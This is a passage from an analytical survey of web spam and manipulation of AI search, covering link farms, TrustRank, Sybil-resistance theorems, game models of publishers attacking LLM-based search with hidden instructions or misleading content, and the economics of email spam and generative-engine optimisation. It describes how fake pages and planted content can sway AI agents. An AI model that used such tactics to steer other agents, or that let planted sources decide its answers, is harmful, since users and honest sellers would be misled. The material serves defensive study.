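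The method needs people to choose the seeds, and Gyöngyi and colleagues tried to limit that work. They first ranked sites by how much of the web a reader could reach by following links from them. Many of the top sites were spam, because spammers had copied an entire web directory with its links. The researchers therefore kept only sites that appeared in a major directory, examined the 1,250 highest-ranked by hand and accepted 178. Each was run by an identifiable institution, such as a university, a government body or a company.

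From this small start, TrustRank removed most spam from the top of the ranking. The researchers sorted sites into 20 bands by TrustRank and 20 by PageRank, then compared the two rankings on a hand-checked sample. The top five TrustRank bands contained virtually no spam, whereas almost a fifth of PageRank's second band was spam. TrustRank moved the spam sites in that band down by seven bands on average. It was much less effective lower in the ranking. Keeping only the top ten bands would have discarded 45% of the good sites in the sample, and 14% of the sites kept would still have been spam, compared with 18% of the whole sample. More than 13 million sites had no incoming links and scored zero, whatever their quality. One of the researchers judged the sample himself, so the exact percentages deserve some caution, but the difference at the top is large.

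TrustRank relies on the observation that good pages seldom link to bad ones. Spammers can exploit the exceptions, because the first term of the farm formula still multiplies whatever trust comes in. For example, a link planted on an unmoderated message board passes on the board's trust. Spammers also built what the paper calls honey pots, pages that offered something useful, such as copies of Unix documentation, but contained hidden links to spam. Honest site owners who linked to the documentation passed trust to the spam.

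This changes what a spammer will pay for, as a rough calculation shows. A link from a page with 10,000 times the average rank and 20 outgoing links passes on 425 times the average, and a link farm raises that to about 1,530 times. Under ordinary PageRank, the spammer could get the same result from about 3,300 free pages, so nobody would pay more for the link than those pages cost to make. Under TrustRank, the free pages are worth nothing, but the link keeps its value if the page it comes from is close enough to the seeds. Such a defence therefore pushes spammers towards trusted pages. They can buy links on these pages, break into them or rent them, as in the arrangements that Google's site reputation policy was written to stop.

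### Why a symmetric score cannot resist fakes

A link farm is one case of a more general problem, in which one party poses as many independent participants in a computer network. In *The Sybil Attack*, Douceur (2002) named this practice and showed that, without a central authority to certify identities, it is always possible except under unrealistic assumptions.

Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, proved that no symmetric scoring rule can make fake links and identities useless. A rule is symmetric if its scores depend only on the pattern of links or ratings, not on who the participants are. PageRank is symmetric, but TrustRank is not, because it treats the seeds differently from other pages.

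Suppose Ann outranks Bob in a network, and Bob creates a fake copy of the whole network, including a fake Ann and a fake Bob, with the copies linked to one another exactly as the originals are. The two halves now have the same shape, so a symmetric score must give the fake Ann the same score as the real one. Bob now controls an identity that ranks as high as Ann. This works against every symmetric score except one that never ranks anyone above anyone else.

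The result does not depend on copying the entire web, which no spammer is going to do. The proof shows only that a successful attack exists, not how much effort it would take, but *Network Economics* (Loiseau, 2016), a set of lecture slides, gives a stronger version, in which no symmetric score resists fakes even if each participant may add only one. Any other way of counting links would therefore have shared PageRank's weakness, as long as it treated all pages alike.

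### Measuring trust from a starting point

Scores that start from a trusted participant can do better. One method treats trust as water pipes. The more Carol trusts Dana, the wider the pipe from Carol to Dana, and each person's score is the largest flow that could reach them from the trusted participant. Suppose the pipes from honest people to Bob have a total capacity of 5. Bob can create a thousand fake identities and connect them with pipes as wide as he likes, but all their water has to come through the pipes from honest people. No fake can score more than 5, so Bob cannot give any identity a higher score than he could have had honestly.

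Bob may still be able to raise his rank by lowering other people's scores. If some of Ann's trust reaches her through him, he can cut it off. Loiseau notes that the flow method therefore protects scores but not ranks, while a method called PathRank, which uses the shortest chain of trust from the starting point, protects both.

A weakness that matters more for AI agents is that the flow method limits each fake's score but not the total, as Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021) point out in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*. If Bob has 100 fakes and each scores 5, their combined score is 500. This can fool an agent that adds up the scores of all the sources recommending a product, though not one that is choosing a single source to trust. The agent that adds up scores could protect itself by measuring one shared flow to all the sources together, which would limit Bob's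 whole group to 5.

A trusted starting point is also not enough by itself. TrustRank starts from trusted seeds, yet a target with a single farm page still multiplies its incoming trust by 3.6. Somebody also has to choose the seeds, and TrustRank's 178 came from institutions, which are unlikely to link to a hobbyist who tests kettles at home.

Theory has produced positive results as well as impossibility results. Christiano (2016), in *Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems*, complained that many reputation systems depend on keeping their algorithms secret, and compared them to cryptography before it had a proper theory. He proposed a system with a proven guarantee of correctness under very pessimistic assumptions. Google's argument that fighting spam depends on obscurity therefore describes current practice, but theory does not show that every reputation system needs secrecy.

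### The cost of cheap names

A fake identity can also help someone escape a bad reputation. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, studied a game in which strangers are paired at random in each round. If both cooperate, each earns 1. If one cheats a cooperating partner, the cheat earns 2 and the partner loses 1. If both cheat, neither earns anything. Players can see the history attached to a partner's name. When names are permanent, almost everyone cooperates, because others will punish a cheat in the next round. But if players can change names freely, a cheat can take a new name and return as an apparent newcomer.

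Players can prevent this by treating newcomers badly. In the arrangement that Friedman and Resnick call "paying your dues", a newcomer cooperates while the established partner is usually allowed to cheat. A player who cheats and then returns as a newcomer therefore loses more than the cheating gained. Genuine newcomers bear the loss, though they have done nothing wrong. If newcomers replace a tenth of the players in each round, average earnings are about 5% lower than under full cooperation.

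Friedman and Resnick proved that no other stable arrangement does significantly better in a large population where people occasionally make mistakes. For example, if everyone trusted newcomers until somebody cheated and then stopped cooperating, the threat would in theory keep players honest, but a single mistake would end cooperation for everyone.

The same logic applies to new websites. An honest kettle tester's week-old site looks much like a spammer's hundredth site, so a search engine has good reason to rank both low until they have some history. This is hard on the tester, but trusting all new sites would make penalties almost useless. Site owners can also sell their domains, a possibility that Friedman and Resnick's model leaves out. Distrust of new sites makes old domains more valuable, which helps explain why spammers buy lapsed ones.

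Friedman and Resnick considered two ways to spare the newcomers. The first is an entry fee for each name. A fee high enough to deter rich cheats would keep out poorer honest people. A domain registration fee has a mild form of this problem, because a company that sells thousands of kettles can easily afford it. The second is an intermediary that issues each person only one certified name per community. With the right encryption, the intermediary can enforce this limit without learning which name each person uses. This would restore nearly full cooperation in the model, but somebody would have to run the scheme, and people would have to accept it.

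### Counting sources that agree

Voting theory is the closest fit for an AI agent that treats agreement among sites as evidence. *Using Mechanism Design to Prevent False-Name Manipulations* (Conitzer and Yokoo, 2010) reviews what happens when people can vote as often as they like under different names. Majority rule fails under these conditions. If two people prefer kettle B and one prefers kettle A, the person who prefers A can win by also voting under two false names.

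They find that, with two options, the best rule under which nobody ever gains from a false name is to choose an option if every vote is for it, and otherwise to toss a coin. A hundred votes for A and one for B would give A and B equal chances. With more than two options, the best rule is even worse, because it picks two of them at random, regardless of the votes, and applies the same procedure to those. A rule that is completely immune to fake votes therefore uses almost none of the information in honest votes.

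An agent doesn't have to accept that bargain, because the result depends on conditions that hold only partly on the web. In the theory, extra votes are free and look just like real ones. A fake review site takes work to write and money to host, and its pages have to rank well enough for the agent to retrieve them. These hurdles give some protection, and would give more if a manipulator needed thousands of pages, as with a link farm, but six fake pages are a majority for an agent that reads ten results. Conitzer and Yokoo make a similar point about online tests that block automated registrations. The tests can stop one person from opening a huge number of accounts, but not from opening a few by hand, and a few may be enough.

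Reviews also differ from votes, which only express preferences, because they contain claims that an agent can check. If three sites report the same noise level, an agent can compare it with an independent laboratory's measurement or look for signs that one company owns all three. If the sites are independent, their agreement is useful evidence, and an agent that ignored it would give worse advice. Agents should therefore count independent sources instead of pages, although independence may be hard to establish when owners hide behind separate domains.

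These theorems don't describe how a language model weighs text. A model has no fixed voting rule. It might be swayed by one confident page or give little weight to how many pages agree, so researchers have run experiments that vary the number of agreeing sources. The theory is still a reason to be cautious about good test results. If an agent lets agreement among unfamiliar sites decide its answer and can't tell who runs them, someone with enough fake sites can exploit it, even if the fakes used in a test did not work.

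Relying on well-known sites would make the agent's judgment less symmetric, and so harder to sway with new fakes, but it would also bring back TrustRank's problem with trusted sites that let anyone write. When Gyöngyi and colleagues checked 1,000 sites by hand, they set aside 22 that hosted personal pages, because each had too many different writers to be good or bad as a whole. They noted that judging individual pages would avoid the problem. An agent that reads Reddit has to go further and judge individual posts, often by authors who can easily take new names.

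## Game models of the arms race between publishers and ranking systems

A seller that could fool a ranking system with fake links or reviews may still choose not to, depending partly on what its competitors do. Game theory studies such choices. A game model lists the players, their possible moves and what each player earns from every combination of moves. Researchers then look for an equilibrium, a combination of moves in which no player can gain by changing its own move alone.

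### Why sellers manipulate even when all of them lose

In an invented example, two companies sell equally good kettles, and an AI agent recommends one of them to each shopper. Every month, each company decides whether to publish misleading reviews. If neither does, each earns 10. If only one does, it earns 14 and the other earns 4. If both do, the reviews cancel out, producing them costs money, and some shoppers stop trusting the agent, so each earns 7.

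A company earns more that month by manipulating, whatever its rival does. It earns 14 instead of 10 if the rival is honest, and 7 instead of 4 if the rival manipulates. Both companies therefore manipulate and earn 7 each, although each would have earned 10 if both had stayed honest. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Companies that compete month after month can sometimes escape it, because each can punish the other later. Suppose both stay honest until one of them manipulates, and after that neither is ever honest again. The breach brings an extra 4 in the first month and costs 3 in every later month. Let w be the weight a company gives to next month's income compared with this month's. The later losses are then worth 3w/(1 − w) today, and honesty pays when:

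3w/(1 − w) ≥ 4, or w ≥ 4/7 (about 0.57)

The weight depends on patience and on the chance of still being in business. It may be close to 1 for an established brand, but it is close to 0 for a spammer who expects to lose a site within weeks and start again under another name. The threat of retaliation therefore does little to deter the spammer.

If the search company imposes an expected penalty of 2 for each month of manipulation, such as a 10% chance of losing 20, a breach gains only 2 in the first month and costs 5 in every later month. This lowers the threshold to 2/7, or about 0.29, so many more companies will be patient enough to stay honest. With an expected penalty above 4, manipulating against an honest rival would lose money even in the first month.

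A model like this can show that penalties help and how large they must be for given earnings. Finding out whether the expected penalty in a real market is 2 or 0.02 requires measuring profits and detection rates.

### Why a partial defence may not help

Hu (2025), in *Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines*, applies the same reasoning to AI search. Two sellers share a market worth 1 in each period. An attack, which may use hidden instructions or misleading content, costs c and succeeds with probability p. If only one attack succeeds, that seller takes the whole market. If both succeed, the sellers share a market that has shrunk to a value β, because users now get worse answers. (Hu bases the shrinkage on experiments by Nestaas and colleagues.) With permanent retaliation, honesty lasts if:

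w ≥ (p − 2c)/(p + (1 − β)p²)

The surprising results come from the p² in this formula. The gain from attacking an honest rival is proportional to p, but the market shrinks only when both attacks succeed, which happens with probability p². A defence that halves the success rate therefore halves the temptation to attack but cuts the expected damage from mutual attacks to a quarter, so it weakens the deterrent more than the temptation.

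For example, suppose an attack costs 0.02, the market shrinks to 0.4 and the sellers have a weight of 0.7. An attack that succeeds 80% of the time isn't worthwhile, because the war that follows would do too much damage. But any success rate between about 18% and 54% makes manipulation worthwhile, so a defence that cut the rate from 80% to 40% would turn honest sellers into manipulators.

If sellers can choose how strong an attack to mount, the most profitable one in this example succeeds about 36% of the time, so a defence that caps success at 40% changes nothing. The cap has to fall below 18% before honesty is more profitable. Hu also shows that if very weak attacks cost almost nothing, no cap above zero can make honesty more profitable.

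These results rest on strong assumptions. Hu gives both sellers the same success rate, so a seller who chooses a mild attack can count on equally mild retaliation. The results also require the market to shrink noticeably. If shoppers believe the false reviews and keep buying, β is close to 1 and a lower success rate always reduces the incentive, although in the example the rate would have to fall to about 13%. The paradox also disappears if a seller answers each breach with a single attack and attacks have a fixed cost. Honesty then requires w ≥ 1 − 2c/p, and that threshold falls as p falls. Hu also assumes that each seller can see whether the other has attacked, but concedes that real sellers see only rankings and citations, and argues that this would make honesty harder to sustain.

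Hu's finding about costs is more robust. Raising the cost of an attack makes honesty easier to sustain under both kinds of retaliation, and a penalty works best if it also applies to failed attempts. Google largely gave up that kind of penalty for bad links in 2016, when it began ignoring them instead of demoting whole sites. Hu also finds that when sellers differ, honesty depends on the seller most tempted to attack, so a single impatient seller with cheap tools can end honesty for everyone.

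The model can't show where real markets lie. Hu roughly estimates c at between 0.00015 and 0.45 by dividing the computing cost of some published attacks by a range of possible profits. At the bottom of that range manipulation is practically free, and at the top it costs almost all of a seller's honest income of 0.5.

### How a ranking rule changes what people write

Search engines generally rank pages by how likely they are to be relevant, a rule researchers call the probability ranking principle. It serves users best if the collection of pages is fixed and one page's usefulness doesn't depend on another's. In *A Game Theoretic Analysis of the Adversarial Retrieval Setting*, Ben Basat, Tennenholtz and Kurland (2017) asked whether the rule is still best when publishers rewrite their pages in response to the ranking.

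Suppose two-thirds of searches are about buying a kettle and one-third are about repairing one. Two equally good publishers each write a page on one of these subjects, and users read only the top result. Both publishers may write about buying. Each gets a third of all searches, and neither would gain by switching to repairs, which would also bring a third. The repair questions then go unanswered, and Ben Basat and colleagues prove that no other ranking rule could prevent this outcome.

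The result changes if one page can cover both subjects. Suppose a combined page serves each reader 90% as well as a dedicated one. Under relevance ranking, the dedicated page wins every buying search, so publishers have no reason to write a combined one. But if the search engine puts the combined page first in about 29% of buying searches, a publisher who writes one earns 0.47 instead of 0.33. Some people who want to buy a kettle then see a slightly worse page than the engine could have shown them, but people with repair questions get answers, and the total value to users rises from 0.67 to at least 0.9.

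Relevance ranking can also fail when publishers differ in skill. For example, one publisher may be a specialist who can write only about buying kettles, and the other a generalist who writes slightly better than the specialist about buying and nearly as well about repairs. The generalist takes the top position for buying, the specialist gets nothing and repairs go uncovered, so users get about half of what they could have had. Ben Basat and colleagues propose choosing the top page by coin toss whenever the weaker page is at least about 68% as good as the better one. The generalist would then win only half of the buying searches, so it would do better by moving to repairs. With two publishers, the best possible outcome under this rule is at most 1.683 times as good as the worst equilibrium, compared with up to twice as good under relevance ranking.

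The analysis assumes that publishers earn exactly as much as their readers benefit. This doesn't hold for spam, because a publisher who profits from a false page has no reason to use extra exposure for something useful. The coin toss would also give half the top positions to any fake that looked 68% as good as the best honest page. The model is better evidence for a point that *Competitive Search* (Kurland and Tennenholtz, 2022) makes about the field as a whole, that authors' incentives have consequences well beyond the need to fight spam.

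Publishers in this model know the ranking rule, whereas real publishers have to infer it from results. Raifer, Raiber and colleagues ran a contest to study how publishers do this, described in *Information Retrieval Meets Game Theory* (2017). Fifty-two students wrote texts of up to 150 words for 31 search queries, with five or six competitors for each query, and earned course credit for ranking high. They didn't know the ranking rule, but after each of the eight rounds they saw how their competitors' texts had ranked.

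The losers imitated the winners, and texts that eventually reached first place had moved closer to earlier winners over several rounds, for example in how many of the query's words they used. Raifer and colleagues explain this with a model in which authors assume that the formula favours some ideal text and scores others lower the further they are from it. After losing, an author knows that moving further from the winner can't help, and that moving past the winner takes more editing than moving part of the way towards it. The real formula did not favour a single ideal text, but the students behaved as if it did. A program that tracked only how the texts changed could often predict which loser would win next. It correctly labelled 87.8% of texts as winners or losers, while labelling every text a loser would have been correct for 75.3%.

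The contest is weak evidence of how often people cheat, because the organizers penalized keyword stuffing and asked for good writing. But it does show a limit to the secrecy that Google relies on against spam, since competitors who can see the results can copy what works without knowing the ranking formula. An AI assistant gives competitors similar information whenever it names its sources, so one successful false review could become a template for many others.

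Language models can do the copying too. For *White Hat Search Engine Optimization using Large Language Models* (2025), Bardas, Mordo and colleagues showed GPT-4o past rankings and asked it to improve a text while staying close to the original. When they inserted its versions into rounds from earlier contests, the two best set-ups gained between 24% and 35% of the places available to them. The students in those rounds couldn't respond to the model's texts, and when new contests allowed them to, the model's lead was small and not statistically significant.

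### Whether the contest settles down

Publishers who keep adjusting their pages may reach a stable state, where none of them wants to change anything, or they may keep adjusting forever. *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Information Retrieval Games* (2018) proved that they always reach a stable state when pages are ranked by relevance and publishers care only about exposure or clicks. *The Search for Stability* (2023) added a penalty for departing from the text a publisher originally wanted to publish, and found two-publisher games with no stable state.

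A small change in the assumptions reverses the result because the top-ranked page gets the whole reward. Each author gains by matching what searchers want slightly better than the other does. Both drift further from their original texts, and the penalty for drifting grows until one gives up and returns to the original. The other can then move back toward their own original, and the race starts again.

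*Learning Dynamics of Strategic Publishers in Generative AI Ecosystems* (Dekel, Madmon and colleagues, 2026) extended this model to AI search. Each document is a point in a space where nearby points have similar content. The AI system's answer blends its own knowledge with the documents closest to the question, and the system gives more credit to documents that resemble the answer. When a publisher edits a page, the edit therefore also changes the answer that all the publishers are trying to match.

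Dekel and colleagues compared three ways of sharing out the credit:

- If the closest document gets all of it, there may be no stable state, and in simulations with five publishers the contest rarely settled.
- The softmax rule gives every document a share that falls smoothly with distance. It can also fail to settle, but it always did in the simulations where the system used every document.
- Under a linear rule, a document's share depends on how much closer it is than the others on average. This rule guarantees stability, but only if the system uses every publisher's document in writing the answer.

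The linear rule works because it ties all the publishers' incentives to a single overall score, which rises whenever any of them makes a profitable change. The score can't rise forever, so the changes must eventually become negligible. The proof fails if the system uses only some of the documents, since a tiny edit can then push a page into or out of the selection. The guarantee therefore doesn't apply to a search agent that reads ten pages from the whole web.

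Stability also doesn't guarantee good answers. In most of the simulations, the winner-takes-all rule gave users more relevant answers and citations than the two more stable rules, though publishers did much worse under it. But the model measures relevance only by distance. A false noise measurement and a true one can have the same position in the model, so even a perfectly stable contest could settle on false pages.

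### Rewarding facts as well as punishing tricks

In *Mechanism Design for Generative Engine*, Xu, Guo and Xiong (2026) simulated "citation wars", in which a program rewrote product pages over five rounds to win citations. The AI search system responded by adding warnings for its language model about the tricks it had detected. By the end, the pages and the answers were worse than they would have been without any rewriting, and the pages had accumulated invented details.

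Their explanation is that manipulation and quality can be hard to separate. In their model, the best strength for a penalty is proportional to B − kρ, or zero if that is negative. B measures how much manipulated visibility a light penalty removes, ρ is the correlation between quality and manipulation, and k reflects the harm from demoting good pages. If the most useful pages are also the most heavily optimized, ρ is high and the best penalty is weaker or zero. A penalty also gives publishers no particular reason to add anything useful.

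The proposed remedy, verifiable-content rewards (VCR), compares each page with its previous version. A rewrite earns credit, up to a limit, for making facts from the earlier version more prominent. For a pair of earbuds, those facts might be an eight-hour battery life, sweat resistance and the weight of each bud. New phrases such as "industry-leading" earn no credit and can raise the page's suspicion score. The system subtracts the credit from that score and shows the language model the pages with the lowest scores first.

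Xu, Guo and Xiong compared VCR with three other defences. These were the results for product searches with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, in percentage points:

| Defence | Share of the rewritten pages' visibility removed | Change in their visibility compared with no rewriting | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn the model | 2.7 | −2.0 | 0.7 |
| Remove suspicious pages | 50.2 | −50.8 | −0.6 |
| Delete typical phrases | −1.0 | 0.0 | −1.0 |
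| VCR | 14.4 | 2.2 | 16.6 |

VCR had the highest sum in all nine combinations of three datasets and three language models, but the sum is a poor measure of defence. By definition, it is positive exactly when the rewritten pages would have gained visibility with no defence. The table's figures imply that this gain would have been about 19% for pages rewritten under VCR and about 1% or less for those rewritten under the other defences. That may mean VCR led to better pages, but it doesn't show that VCR stopped more manipulation. The direct quality ratings are more informative and show a modest improvement. On a scale from 0 to 1, a language model rated the rewritten pages 0.760 under VCR and 0.741 under the next-best defence. Answers scored 0.520 and 0.515.

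The incentive still worked reasonably well when the rewriting program was given the rule and tried to exploit it. VCR's score fell but stayed well above that of warnings alone. The penalty was still necessary, because without it the program collected the reward while continuing to manipulate.

A more serious weakness against misleading content is that VCR treats a fact as verified if the page's previous version supports it. A new page earns no credit because it has no previous version, but a kettle review that has contained an invented noise measurement since it was published could later earn credit for moving that number to the top. Checking against other pages doesn't easily solve this. When Xu, Guo and Xiong let the manipulator create a second page to support its inventions and used that page as evidence, many of the false claims escaped the penalty. The system would need outside sources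 that the manipulator can't write, a problem the researchers leave to future work.

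## What spam costs and earns

Much of the best evidence on the real profits and costs that game models need comes from studies of email spam, advertising pages and counterfeit goods published between 2008 and 2014. Their figures fit into one sum:

profit = visits × conversion × margin − production − placement − expected loss

Visits is the number of people who reach the spammer's page, conversion is the share of them who buy, and margin is what the spammer keeps from each sale. Production is the cost of making the material. Placement is the cost of getting people to see it, for example by sending emails, buying links or paying a site to publish an article. The expected loss is the chance of being caught multiplied by what the spammer would then lose.

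### Twenty-eight sales from 350 million emails

In 2008 the Storm botnet, a network of hijacked computers, was sending emails that advertised an online pharmacy. Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008), in *Spamalytics*, measured how many of these emails led to a sale. They let Storm infect machines of their own, which then relayed the operators' instructions to other infected computers. Along the way they changed the links, so that anyone who clicked reached a harmless copy of the pharmacy's site. The botnet sent the emails it would have sent anyway, and the researchers counted what followed over 26 days:

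| Stage | Number | Share of addresses targeted |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses targeted | 347,590,389 | 100% |
| Emails accepted by a mail server (estimate) | 82.7 million | 23.8% |
| Visits to the site | 10,522 | 0.003% |
| Attempts to buy | 28 | 0.000008% |

The 28 orders totaled $2,731.88, or just under $98 each, and all but one were for male-enhancement products. The copied site showed an error message at checkout, so the researchers had to assume that everyone who tried to buy would have paid.

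Spammers who advertise for online pharmacies usually work on commission, which Kanich and colleagues put at 40 to 50% of the sale. At 50%, the income side of the sum is:

10,522 visits × 0.266% × $48.78 = about $1,366

The retail price for sending spam was a little under $80 per million emails, or about $27,800 for this campaign. A spammer who paid that price would have lost some $26,400, even without counting production costs or expected loss. Kanich and colleagues inferred that Storm's operators probably ran the pharmacy campaign themselves and so did not pay the retail price. They point out that the campaign used nearly the same mix of addresses as the emails that spread Storm itself, which only its operators had a reason to send.

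The researchers' machines handled about 1.5% of Storm's traffic. Extrapolating to the whole network gives sales of around $3.5 million a year, but Kanich and colleagues call this kind of extrapolation dangerous. By chance alone, a count of 28 could have been anywhere between about 19 and 40.

The figures per visit are more useful for comparison with search spam. Each visit earned about 13 cents in commission but cost about $2.64 in emails to generate, because nearly everyone ignored the message. Someone who finds a pharmacy through a search is already looking for one and is probably more willing to buy, so Storm's conversion rate may understate that of search spam. Kanich and colleagues strongly warn against applying Storm's rate to other settings. The margin is also uncertain, since Castillo and Davison cite $6 for a sale of Viagra in 2005, about an eighth of the $49 used here.

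Later work tried to estimate both costs and revenue. *The Underground Economy of Spam* approximated the cost of a campaign using data from the control servers of another botnet, Cutwail. In *Show Me the Money*, Kanich, Weaver and colleagues studied revenue and described existing knowledge of the number and value of orders such shops received as "poor at best".

### Pages that live on advertising

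Many search spammers earn their money from the advertisements on their pages and have nothing to sell. In *Fashion Crimes*, Moore, Leontiadis and Christin (2011) studied ad-funded sites that target trending searches. From July 2010 to April 2011, they took terms from Google's hourly list of fast-rising searches and looked each one up on Google and Yahoo every four hours. One site, eworldpost.com, appeared in the results for 549 of these terms. In a screenshot of one of its pages, advertisements leave only eight words of the article visible.

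The researchers trained a program to recognize such sites from their internal links, their links to other sites, and the presence of advertising. It classified about 87% of test cases correctly, and the researchers removed likely mistakes by hand. They left out sites with shoddy articles that people seemed to have written, because including them would have produced too many false alarms. The results are therefore of little use for judging content farms like Demand Media's.

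Moore and colleagues found 629 advertising sites. These made up about a third of 1% of all the domains in the results, but at least one of them appeared for 77% of the trending terms. They used the sites' positions, the popularity of each search and earlier research on how often people click each result to estimate that the sites received 39 million visits in nine months, or about 4.3 million a month.

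That is about 6,800 visits a month for the average site. At two cents a visit, a rate chosen for illustration, the site would earn $136 a month. This makes sense as a business only if pages cost almost nothing to produce. Many of these did, because programs assembled them from search-engine snippets or lightly altered copies of other people's articles. Owning many sites also helps. Of the 629 sites, 193 were linked in one tightly connected group, and 130 of those were on just seven hosting networks, which suggests a single operator or a group working together.

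The sites did best where competition was weak. They appeared in the top ten results for 60% of terms that drew fewer than 1,000 searches a day at their peak, but for only 17% of terms that drew more than 100,000. They were also less common for terms with high advertising prices, although those terms would have earned more. This is a concern for AI search, because an agent that splits a question into several narrow queries may often search for things that few good pages cover.

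Pages that infect visitors' computers with malware did well on the same kinds of search terms. Moore and colleagues concluded that, for an operator who cares only about profit and does not fear arrest, malware and advertising are substitutes. Cutting off advertising income might therefore push some operators into spreading malware.

### Following purchases to the banks

A shop that sells counterfeit pills has to collect its customers' money, usually by credit card. In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011) asked which part of the business would be hardest to replace. They gathered nearly a billion web addresses from spam sent between August and October 2010, visited the sites and grouped those that sold pharmaceuticals, replica luxury goods or software. They found only 45 affiliate programs behind 69,002 domains. These businesses run the shops and pay spammers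 a commission for bringing customers.

The researchers then tried to place 120 orders with the major programs. Banks authorized 76 of them, and the card records showed which bank had handled each payment for the seller. Three banks served the programs behind more than 95% of the spam-advertised goods in the study. This figure assumes that every site in a program used the same bank, which was true in all but two cases.

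Other parts of the business were also concentrated, but they were easy to replace. One company had registered almost 40% of the domains, but a new domain could cost less than a dollar. Basic hosting that stayed online despite complaints started at about $30 a month. A new account for taking card payments, however, took days or weeks to arrange, and few banks would knowingly accept a client in this business.

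A seller who loses an account can also lose the money in it. Banks commonly hold back 10% of a high-risk seller's revenue for 90 to 180 days, in case customers dispute their payments. At its estimated sales of $3.5 million a year, Storm's pharmacy would have between $86,000 and $173,000 held back at any one time.

McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012), in *Priceless*, examined what happened when brand owners began to use this weakness. A brand owner would buy a counterfeit of its own product and report the sale to the card network. The network then identified the seller's bank and told it to act or face fines. McCoy and colleagues placed 429 successful orders with 40 programs over two years and obtained details of roughly 170 complaints. In nearly all cases the account named in a complaint went out of use within 30 days. The next orders showed what the program did afterwards:

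| Outcome after an account went out of use | With a complaint (48 accounts) | Without a complaint (185 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| The program used the same bank again | 10% | 36% |
| The program used another bank | 69% | 45% |
| No later order succeeded | 21% | 18% |

Complaints were clearly associated with a change of bank, but the share of accounts after which no order succeeded was barely higher with a complaint than without one. For software, the share was 6 of 16 accounts after a complaint and 8 of 44 without one, while for pharmacies it was slightly lower after a complaint. These numbers are small, brand owners did not choose their targets at random, and some shops may have refused an order because they recognized an undercover buyer.

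The better evidence that complaints could close a business comes from sellers of counterfeit software. In November 2011 a large software company began filing complaints against every program it could find that sold counterfeit software, and against each new account those programs opened. One program told its spammers that it was closing while it looked for another bank, and a poster on a Russian-language forum wrote that all the programs selling software had closed. Complaints against pharmacies were less thorough, and more of them survived.

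The surviving sellers adapted in ways that lost them sales. Some asked new customers for a photo of their driving licence to keep out undercover buyers, and one spammer complained that only about 10% of his orders went through. Others disguised the payments. In 2010, close to 90% of pharmacy transactions carried the correct business code, but by the last two months of the study about 70% were labelled as something else, such as cosmetics or groceries.

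Park (2016), in *Active Data Collection Techniques to Understand Online Scammers and Cybercriminals*, reports a similar result for services that knock websites offline for a fee. Pressure on their payment system limited what the operators could do and made accepting payments riskier.

### Which term each countermeasure attacks

The countermeasures that search companies, banks and brand owners have used affect different parts of the sum:

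| Term | Ways to attack it |
|---|---|
| Visits | Demote pages, keep them out of the index or filter emails |
| Conversion | Force shops to demand documents that put buyers off |
| Margin | Charge high-risk sellers 10% or more to process a payment, against under 2% for an ordinary shop |
| Production | Discount copied or mass-produced text, so that each page takes more work |
| Placement | Ignore links from unknown sites, so that spammers must pay for links from trusted ones |
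| Expected loss | Close payment accounts and keep the money in them, or penalize a whole site |

A spammer's income is the product of visits, conversion rate and margin, so halving any one of them halves the income. That can be enough to stop a spammer with high costs. It does much less to one whose pages are nearly free, because the spammer can respond to a filter that catches nine pages out of ten by producing ten times as many. As pages become cheaper to produce, defences that raise the cost of placement or the expected loss therefore become more important.

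Closing a payment account was unusual because it imposed a large loss even on people who could replace a penalized site for a dollar.

Counterfeit sellers also used search results, and penalties against them were less effective. Wadleigh, Drew and Moore, in *The E-Commerce Market for "Lemons"*, checked the results of 225 searches for 25 brands between January and August 2014. A program they had trained to recognize sites selling fakes flagged 32% of the results. David Wang and colleagues, in *Search + Seizure* (2014), spent eight months following 52 campaigns that promoted fake luxury goods. They judged both demoting sites in search results and seizing their domains promising, but found neither was quick or comprehensive enough to do broad damage to the trade.

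Justin Rao and David Reiley, in *The Economics of Spam* (2012), estimated that email spam cost American companies and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million worldwide. Society therefore lost about $100 for every dollar they earned. This ratio can't be applied directly to misleading content on the web, because email spam wastes the time of people who never buy anything, while a false product review mainly harms those who believe it and the honest companies that lose the sale. But the estimate shows that a trade can be worth suppressing even when the people in it earn little.

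### The same sum for an AI recommendation

For a company that wants AI assistants to recommend it, the number of recommendations replaces the number of visits. *GEO Is the New SEO* (Kapelke, 2025) describes how First Page Sage, an optimization firm, promotes itself with about 70 pages on its own site, each meant to convince AI systems that it is the leading firm for a particular industry, such as aviation, staffing or electrical contracting. When asked about the best search optimization agency for cybersecurity companies, ChatGPT put First Page Sage near the top and described it as frequently ranked first, citing one of the firm's own pages as the source.

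Evan Bailyn, the firm's chief executive, told Kapelke that AI platforms "really trust" such a page if its criteria are good and it seems "a little scientific". Bailyn sells optimization, so his claim is partly an advertisement. The pages may also be accurate. Still, the example shows that placement can be cheap, since First Page Sage didn't have to buy a link or pay another site to publish anything.

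Kapelke gives no prices for GEO work. Prices would show only what clients hope to gain, and there is little evidence of what they actually gain. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* mentions marketers who say that optimizing for AI raised their customers' profits, but describes their reports as anecdotal. It also cites an estimate that conventional SEO is an industry of more than $80 billion a year. That total includes both honest and deceptive work, and does not measure the return on either.

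Companies may buy GEO services out of fear, even without good evidence that the services are profitable. Kapelke cites a survey of 253 marketing leaders, run by the research company Gartner, for the forecast that brands will lose at least half of their visitors from ordinary search by 2028. A company that believes this may pay for GEO to avoid falling behind its competitors, like the two kettle companies that both manipulate and end up poorer.

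An example with invented numbers shows what cheaper writing changes. Suppose that one in 100 people who see a kettle recommended buys it, and that the maker earns $10 on each sale. A recommendation is then worth 10 cents. For a marketing agency, perhaps only one in 1,000 becomes a client, but each client brings $20,000, so a recommendation is worth $20. Seventy articles at the $15 that Demand Media paid in 2009 cost $1,050. If a language model writes them for 15 cents each, they cost $10.50. The number of recommendations needed to cover the cost is:

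| | Value of one recommendation | At $15 an article | At 15 cents an article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kettle maker | $0.10 | 10,500 | 105 |
| Marketing agency | $20 | 53 | 1 |

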